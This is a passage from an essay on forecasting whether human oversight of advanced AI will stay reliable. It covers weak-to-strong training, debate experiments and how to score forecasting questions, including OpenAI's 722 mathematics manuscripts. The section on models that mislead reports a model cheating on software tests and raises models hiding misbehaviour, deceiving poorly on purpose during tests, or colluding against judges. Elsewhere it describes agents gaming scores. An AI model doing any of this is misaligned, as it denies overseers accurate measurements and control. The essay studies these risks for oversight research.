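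Rahman and colleagues had more encouraging results. Their model judges scored 69.8%, their human judges scored 70.1%, and models given human-like personas scored 78.5%. But judges with the same average score can make different errors. Two judges who each score 70% on two-choice questions may agree on as few as 40% of them.

The result of weak-to-strong training also depends on which mistakes the supervisor makes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the student's gain to complementary knowledge. A student that scores 60% and a teacher that scores 70% may know different things, which could explain how the student reaches 75% after training. If so, the gain from human supervision depends on how much people's knowledge overlaps with the strong model's. An experiment with a small model as supervisor does not measure that overlap.

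The premise is more likely to hold for findings about human biases. Recchia and colleagues note that even highly trained judges may assume that a generally competent model is also competent at the task at hand. An expert judging a superhuman system would be in much the same position as the study's lay participants judging GPT-4.

### Leaked knowledge and imitated errors

Burns and colleagues name two remaining differences between their experiments and the problem they want to solve, and say both could make their results too optimistic.

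Burns and colleagues describe one difference between their experiments and future oversight, which they call pre-training leakage. Their models had probably already read something like the test questions, such as simple science questions on internet forums. Future models may acquire superhuman abilities through reinforcement learning or other training in which no human text states the answers. Burns and colleagues think knowledge gained this way may be harder to bring out. They also suspect that leakage inflates the results of simple prompting more than those of fine-tuning.

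"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested weak supervision on images without leakage, meaning that the strong models had not already seen human labels in pretraining. AlexNet, an early image classifier, supplied labels for DINO models, which had learned from unlabelled pictures. A simple classifier trained on top of the DINO models with AlexNet's labels recovered about 40% to 60% of the performance gap between AlexNet and the same setup trained on correct labels. Leakage therefore can't be the whole explanation for weak-to-strong gains. Still, people are good at recognising objects in photographs, so the test provides little evidence about abilities that no human has.

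The other difference is the risk that a future model will reproduce its human raters' mistakes because it can predict them. Suppose human raters are right about 80% of answers. A student that is always correct will agree with 80% of their labels, while one that predicts their labels might agree with 95%. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours imitation, and collecting more labels from the same raters would not help.

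Changes to training can discourage imitation somewhat. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the confidence loss made students agree with their supervisors less often. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that a strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels. But *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its framework, training briefly on weak labels does not bring the student arbitrarily close to the truth, however much data it has.

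Awano and Suzuki's proof that weak labels can bring out knowledge from pre-training is the best theoretical support for the premise. However, a student that can also predict its raters' mistakes can fit the labels better by reproducing those mistakes than by answering correctly.

### Smooth change with the capability gap

Three measurements can't show what happens at a much larger gap. Suppose overseers catch 85%, 81% and 76% of a model's errors when the capability gap is 1, 2 and 3 units. A forecaster could fit a straight line or an S-shaped curve:

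$$\text{line: } 89.7-4.5g \qquad\qquad \text{S-curve: } \frac{86}{1+e^{\,g-5}}$$

where $g$ is the gap and the result is the percentage of errors caught.

| Capability gap | Measured | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 84% |
| 2 | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| 3 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 4 | – | 72% | 63% |
| 6 | – | 63% | 23% |

Both curves fit every measurement to within one percentage point, but at a gap of 6, overseers miss 37% of errors on one curve and 77% on the other. The S-curve is a reasonable guess if overseers cope well while they can follow an argument and then quickly lose track.

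More data at the same gaps would hardly help. To have an 80% chance of telling the curves apart, a researcher would need judgments on about 7,700 wrong outputs at a gap of 2, but only a little over 200 at a gap of 4.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the steps on any measure of AI capability are not equal in size, as degrees Celsius are. A relation that looks smooth on one rating scale could therefore bend sharply on another.

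Someone who expects smooth change can reply that forecasters don't need to extrapolate far ahead all at once. They can measure oversight again with each generation of models and notice a departure from the trend while it is still small. This is sensible if each round of results arrives before the next generation of models.

### Models that mislead

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Cheating can therefore make it hard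 to measure the capability gap between a model and its overseer.

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see. But according to The Decoder, METR also warned that if future models misbehaved much less, it might worry that they had "learned to evade detection". A model that isn't caught cheating could be honest or good at hiding it.

Researchers simulate deception by assigning a model a false answer or telling it to hide a flaw. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their debates assume the two debaters really oppose each other, and that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. They add that playing an AI that escapes in a story is very different from actually escaping. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* argues that existing debate experiments do not generalise to other oversight procedures. It proposes a common measure of how strongly a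 procedure favours telling the truth over deceiving, called the agent score difference.

These simulations may even be too pessimistic, because a model instructed to mislead should be harder to oversee than one that makes honest mistakes. That holds only if the model misleads as well as it can. A model with the goal of appearing harmless could deliberately do a poor job of deceiving during the test.

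### Tasks without known answers

Researchers can score an experiment because someone has already established the correct answers, usually with a source text, a proof or a set of software tests. Overseers can often check answers against the same material, but it may not exist for tasks whose answers nobody has established.

Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback they gave participants after each question has no counterpart when supervisors are genuinely uncertain.

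Capability tests have a similar bias. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. In real workplaces, people may disagree about whether someone did a job well even after it is finished.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's evaluation of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. METR's tests now include more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

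If models are weakest where answers are hardest to check, the overseers' job is easier for now, because they have less superhuman work of that kind to check. Solutions to some unsolved problems are also easy to check, such as a formal proof that settles a mathematical question. But a model that judges philosophical arguments badly would also be poor at helping people check them.

### Progress in oversight methods

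Capability researchers can run the same tests on each new model and plot a trend. Oversight researchers have mostly changed the task, the judges and the baseline from one study to the next, so their results don't give a rate of improvement.

Progress may also come in jumps, as it did when Anthropic's research agents far outscored the human baseline within five days. Other attempts achieve little. Recchia and colleagues tried to automate human skill by showing GPT-3.5 a conversation from each of their 192 participants and asking it to imitate that person's questioning strategy on 72 new questions. The model normally got 75% of these right. The best conversation raised its score to 84.9%, but with 192 attempts on so few questions, a gain that large could easily be luck.

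The main argument for expecting steady progress is that developers can build assistants for overseers from the same models that need oversight, so both should improve together. Debate relies on this. However, METR's results suggest that models are currently improving faster at tasks with checkable answers than at judgement, where overseers most need help.

### Results that arrive late

Even if all seven premises hold, a result can't be a leading indicator if it is published after the outcome it is supposed to predict. Recchia and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 in their main experiment. Their preprint appeared in July 2025 and their conference paper in March 2026, 33 months after the model. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, which dates from November 2025, as their debater, and their paper appeared only 11 months later.

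Capabilities grew greatly over the longer of these delays. Lee gives METR's time horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a 180-fold increase. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 a month before Recchia's conference paper. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours would be a 75-fold increase. At the more recent pace of one doubling about every four months, the horizon would have grown nearly sevenfold during Carro's shorter delay.

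AI progress also seems to have sped up. METR spent 11 weeks investigating research inside Anthropic in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, an 11-month delay covers as much progress as about 21 months used to.

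80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's overall estimate as about twice the earlier speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure, and Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence. Anthropic has not released some of the measured models, so outside researchers start even further behind than publication dates suggest.

Whether a result comes before the outcome it is used to predict depends on the date being forecast. Carro's study appeared 38 months before December 2029, but a forecaster using it to predict oversight in that month has to extrapolate over 49 months, because the debater model was released 11 months before the study appeared. For models already in use when the study appeared, it shows how oversight worked on an older system.

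Findings about people should stay valid longer than findings about models. GPT-4's poor research guidance is weak evidence about what a current model would write. But people who become more confident in wrong answers after researching them will probably still do so with a newer model, unless the model's help or their own training changes how they check answers.

Experiments with model judges can be published sooner than those with human judges. Elasky's debate study came out in May 2026 and included Opus 4.6, released that February. But relying on such experiments means assuming that model judges behave like people. Human studies can also be quick. Shi and colleagues collected more than 35,000 judgments in two months.

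### Building the forecast

A careful forecaster starts with a precise target, such as the earlier example of limits on mathematicians' error rates in December 2029. She then estimates how likely current results are to carry over, what they predict if they do, and what to expect if they don't.

Past carry-over tests give a base rate. Count a result as carrying over if it kept at least half of its original gain in a new setting. Of ten tests reported earlier, four did:

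- two of the Anthropic agents' methods when applied to mathematics;
- ordinary weak-to-strong training on unfamiliar preference data, and on unfamiliar reviews with Qwen models.

Six did not:

- the same two methods on code, one of which only just missed;
- one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4;
- ordinary training on unfamiliar images, and on unfamiliar reviews with Llama models;
- Google DeepMind's evidence display when the same raters returned.

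The 95% interval around this 40% is about 17% to 69%, and it should be wider because the ten tests come from only three projects. None of the tests involved a superhuman system or a model trained to deceive its overseer, so a weight below 40% seems reasonable.

To estimate the trend, a forecaster should fit several plausible curves and date each result by its model's release date. The uncertainty interval should account for differences between study designs as well as sampling error.

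Anyone extrapolating from these results also needs a fallback estimate in case the assumptions fail and the trend is uninformative. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Among the studies from 2022 and 2023, the review found that the combination was neither better nor worse overall. These findings are a reason for caution about how much human overseers will add, although few of the experiments tested methods designed for oversight.

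The forecast combines the three numbers:

$$P(\text{target met}) = w\,T + (1-w)\,F$$

Here $w$ is the probability that the premises hold well enough for the trend to be informative, $T$ is the chance of meeting the target according to the trend, and $F$ is the chance according to the fallback. Calculating $w$ by multiplying a probability for each of the seven premises, which would give 48% if each were 90%, wrongly assumes that the premises are independent. The carry-over tests also already reflect the failure of some premises, so multiplying these probabilities with the base rate would count those failures twice.

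For example, if $w = 0.3$, $T = 0.6$ and $F = 0.2$, the forecast is 32%. If very good results in new experiments raised $T$ to 0.9, the forecast would rise only to 41%. If $T$ stayed at 0.6 but better carry-over tests raised $w$ to 0.6, the forecast would rise to 44%.

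## Which future results should change a forecast, and by how much

Suppose a forecaster, after weighing the premises, gives an oversight procedure a 30% chance of being reliable at a stated date. The likelihood ratio of a new study's result determines how much she should change that estimate.

### Turning a result into a new forecast

The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. A 30% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 7, and

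$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{reliable})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{not reliable})}$$

If a result has a 60% chance of appearing when the procedure will be reliable and a 20% chance when it won't, the likelihood ratio is 3. Seeing that result would move the odds from 3:7 to 9:7, raising a 30% forecast to 56%. A high performance gap recovered (PGR) on one small dataset is much weaker evidence, because students often outperform their supervisors whether or not people can check the students' work. If the chances of a high PGR were 80% with a reliable procedure and 70% with an unreliable one, the ratio would be 1.14 and the forecast would rise from 30% to only 33%. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody can measure them until the outcomes of some forecasts of this kind are known.

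Failures should also change the forecast. If the first result does not appear, the ratio is 40% to 80% and the forecast falls to 18%. A low PGR alone would lower the forecast to 22%. This is a larger change than a high PGR would cause, because a high PGR is expected whether or not the forecast comes true.

### What limits the size of an update

A study can show that a method works for its own judges and tasks, but the forecaster still has to ask how closely that result is tied to reliable oversight in the future. Suppose there is a 74% chance that debate really helps people check a frontier model if future oversight will be reliable, and a 23% chance if it won't. A study with 80% power and a 2.5% risk of a false success would then succeed with probabilities of about 60% and 20%, as in the first example. Success in a study with no random error would raise the forecast only to 58%, so a larger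 sample would add almost nothing.

Unreported attempts weaken the evidence far more. If researchers run 20 independent versions of the study and report only the best one, a false success becomes quite likely, and the same headline result should raise the forecast only to about 40%. In a small study with 30% power, a null result is likely even if debate works, so it should lower the forecast to about 27% instead of 18%.

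Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Two independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 30% forecast to 79%. But a second study by the same team with the same design would probably succeed once the first had. Suppose its chance of success was then 90% if the forecast outcome is going to happen and 70% if it isn't. The first success would raise the forecast to 56%, and the second would raise it only to 62%.

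### The results that would move a forecast most

The table ranks five possible results by how far each would move a 30% forecast on average, and includes a high PGR on one small dataset for comparison. The probabilities are again illustrative.

| Design | What would count as success | Chance of success if oversight will be reliable / if not | Forecast after success | Forecast after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
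| People check a frontier model's chosen answers, with a new method or under open consultancy | The method cuts false acceptances by at least 10 points and adds at most 3 points of false rejections | 60% / 20% | 56% | 18% |
| A model trains against a judge | Neither of the judge's error rates rises by more than 5 points during training | 60% / 25% | 51% | 19% |
| People use one procedure on successive generations of models, with tasks registered in advance | False acceptances rise by at most 5 points between the narrowest and widest capability gaps | 50% / 25% | 46% | 22% |
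| Researchers apply a method found on small models to a production model | It keeps at least half its PGR on two new datasets | 60% / 45% | 36% | 24% |
| People and model judges assess the same outputs | They mostly accept the same wrong outputs | 50% / 40% | 35% | 26% |
| A student learns from weak labels on one small dataset | PGR above 0.8 | 80% / 70% | 33% | 22% |

The first design ranks highest because it puts people in the position of ordinary users, who face a model that is usually right and chooses its own answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published success of this kind, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported gains with models as judges rather than people. The method would fail this test if people in a large study accepted about as many errors with it as without it.

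Such a study would need about 350 wrong outputs per arm to detect a fall in false acceptances from 40% to 30%. If the model is right nine times in ten, the study would also need about nine right outputs for each wrong one, or the judges will have reason to distrust the model more than users do. The total is then about 3,500 judgments per arm, or 7,000 for both. Shi and colleagues collected five times that many in two months.

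*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes a low-effort check that researchers could run first, measuring the critic's advantage over the judge and the judge's willingness to verify claims. If the critic is no better than unaided people, a null result is nearly certain, so it should hardly change the forecast.

Training against a judge comes second because it has caused the most consistent failures so far. False acceptances matter more than false rejections because, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains, accepting a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A critic that came to win almost every exchange would count as a failure, even if the model's own solutions kept improving. Results with human judges would change the forecast more, but training needs far more verdicts than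 people can easily give.

When tests widen the gap between overseer and model, most of the information comes from the newest and strongest model. Overseers could do well at every gap tested and still fail at a slightly wider one, so there is a 25% chance of success even if future oversight will not be reliable. A sudden rise in false acceptances at the widest gap would be evidence against reliable oversight. Recchia and colleagues also call for tests of whether a method keeps working as problems get harder and models more capable.

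A method that works at production scale would show that small experiments can guide work on large models, but it would still be evidence only about elicitation. The method tried on Claude Sonnet 4 failed at that scale. Researchers should also fix the method in advance and score it once. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, agents gamed the score unless their submissions were very strictly limited, such as to about ten in hundreds of hours.

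Agreement between human and model judges changes the forecast little by itself, since both could be wrong. It would mainly affect how much weight to give other evidence. If human and model judges accepted the same wrong outputs, a forecaster could treat the many experiments with model judges almost as if the judges had been people. If debate kept helping people while misleading models, as in Carro's study, the forecaster should discount those experiments further.

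### Headlines that should move it little

Some important-sounding results are about equally likely whether or not oversight will be reliable, so they should change a forecast little. One example would be a report that AI agents had beaten human researchers at weak-to-strong training. The agents studied by Wen and colleagues noticed that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, and they also grouped programs by which model had written them. Both tricks raise a score without using the weak supervisor.

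A report that people working with AI beat both people alone and AI alone should also change a forecast only a little, unless it gives separate results for the cases where the model was wrong, because people deferring to the model can produce the same result. A bigger advantage for debate over assigned consultancy should change a forecast only a little too, because a model that is better at lying can produce it.

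News that an AI system has solved a famous problem is mostly evidence that the capability gap has widened. A forecaster should change her forecast more if the solution comes with a new way to check it, but only for tasks that the check covers. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes an improvement in checking. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check step by step. By 9 November, according to the company, the same job took 30 hours.

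That should considerably raise a forecast about mathematicians in 2029 if the procedure lets them use such tools, because they would then mainly have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. It should not change a forecast about judging research plans.

### The 722 manuscripts

Someone could also score a case from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 problems, and withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them, and promises more.

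Sources differ on how many results had such a check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository for a figure of about 42% of the main results, while Quanta Magazine reports about a third. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative's estimate that about half the results were released without full verification. The sources may be counting different things, since one problem can have several manuscripts and one manuscript can contain several results.

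A single sign error led to the three withdrawals, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It broke the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating a citation. Fakti.bg reported that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

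Expert checking since then has been patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The article's author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the release, and it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". Until that result is confirmed or refuted, nobody can tell whether the older model caught an error or rejected a correct proof.

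In late November, the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still unchecked, according to 72news.ru's *Математики обеспокоились способностью ИИ решать сложные задачи* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, although the result had already simplified his work. Researchers may therefore start to rely on a result before anyone has checked it.

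The early withdrawals cover 0.4% of the manuscripts, or 2.4% when revisions are included. These figures don't give an error rate because nobody has reported how many manuscripts experts have properly checked. Human papers also contain mistakes. According to Quanta Magazine, the start-up Axiom Math reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers when it formalised a huge theorem about finite groups.

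Some of the 722 manuscripts were almost certain to contain errors, whether or not mathematicians will be reliable overseers in 2029. If the chance of a withdrawal was 95% assuming they will be reliable and 98% assuming they won't, then news of a withdrawal should lower a 30% forecast of reliability to 29%.

Even a complete count of errors in the published manuscripts would not give the two rates that define oversight reliability. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Checking every published manuscript would show what share of the outputs OpenAI accepted were wrong, but not how many wrong outputs it rejected or how many right ones it held back. Sutherland wants the company to publish its failures too, which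 would help.

A better test would use manuscripts that have no machine check yet. Researchers could give each manuscript to several mathematicians, with AI assistance and a fixed time limit, and record how likely each thinks it is to be right. Later formal proofs and refutations would show which manuscripts were right, and the researchers could then calculate both error rates for tasks nobody had done before.

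### Writing a question that resolves

Sutherland's expectation is a forecast, but it has no deadline and no standard for how serious an error must be to count. A forecasting question needs such details in advance. For instance, it could ask whether at least 10% of a random sample of the unformalised results will be found wrong by 31 December 2027.

Answering this question first requires a fixed list of results, which *OpenAI Math Collection (2026)* could supply. As of 7 October 2026, it listed 103 families of related results, with 188 papers, in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and neighbouring fields, and marked the families that had a Lean proof. Saving a copy would prevent anyone from choosing the sample after seeing which results had failed.

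"Machine-checked" also needs a definition. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* discusses OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the theorem may still be proved even though the check does not cover the paper's argument.

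People also have to compare the formal statement with the claim in words. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, says that experts assessing another OpenAI result, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, mainly made this comparison.

A later result can confirm a manuscript's claim without confirming its argument. One October family claims that the exponent for matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is at most 9/4. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, with the main claim formalised in Lean. If the new proof is right, so is the October claim, but the October argument could still be wrong, and an overseer who rejected it might have been correct.

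A workable rule would therefore include the following:

- A result counts as right if a Lean proof exists and two independent mathematicians confirm that it matches the manuscript's main claim and argument.
- It counts as wrong if OpenAI withdraws it, or if two independent mathematicians confirm an error that nobody has repaired by the deadline.
- Corrected citations, misprints and repaired gaps do not count as errors.
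- A paid panel examines whatever is still undecided at the deadline.

The last condition matters because right and wrong results may not resolve at the same speed. A correct proof can pass a Lean check within days, while an unreadable one may go unchecked for years. Suppose that in a sample of 60 results, 40 are right, 5 are wrong and 15 stay undecided. The share that is wrong could be anything from 8% to 33%. Dropping the undecided results would give 11% and lead to a yes that the evidence does not support.

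Five wrong results are also too few to measure how often an overseer accepts wrong results. Even if she had rejected all five, her true rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. A useful estimate would probably require results from the whole repository and later releases.

### Choosing questions with conditional trees

A forecasting question isn't useful if neither answer would change anyone's mind, even if it resolves cleanly. The Forecasting Research Institute has a method for finding informative questions, called conditional trees. Experts name earlier events that would change their forecast of a distant outcome and arrange them as branches. Forecasters then estimate the outcome's probability for each branch, and the best questions are those whose answers would change the estimate most.

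For a single yes-or-no question, the average size of the move has a simple formula:

$$\text{average move}=2\,p\,(1-p)\,|a-b|$$

Here $p$ is the current forecast that oversight will be reliable, $a$ is the chance of a yes if it will be, and $b$ is the chance of a yes if it won't. With $p=0.3$, the large study with human judges moves the forecast by 17 percentage points on average, and a PGR result on one small dataset moves it by 4. A question about the human study is therefore about four times as informative by this measure.

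The tree becomes useful when questions depend on each other. Suppose a forecaster first asks whether a method will beat open consultancy with human judges by the end of 2027, and then whether a judge will stay reliable under training by the end of 2028. With the probabilities from the ranked table, and assuming that the first answer does not change the likelihood ratios for the second, the four branches are:

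| Human judges beat open consultancy | Judge stays reliable under training | Judge becomes unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76% | 41% |
| No | 34% | 10% |

In a real tree, experts would give separate probabilities for the second question in each branch. For example, if people can't catch a model's errors even before training, a judge that stays equally bad during training isn't encouraging.

Of the oversight studies, the one by Engels and colleagues comes closest to a numerical forecast, but its estimates have no date and involve no human overseer, so they can't be scored as they stand. A forecaster could turn them into questions that can be scored by naming two future models, the game they would play and a deadline for playing it.

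Other questions could draw on companies' own records. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that nobody knows how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. They propose 14 measures of automated AI research and its effects, including retrospective studies of how well oversight worked and incidents in which AI systems subvert the research. They rate the retrospective studies as the hardest oversight measure for companies to carry out. A question about the share of AI-introduced errors that human reviewers missed would be closer to the forecast target than any PGR, but it could resolve only if a company collected and published the figure.
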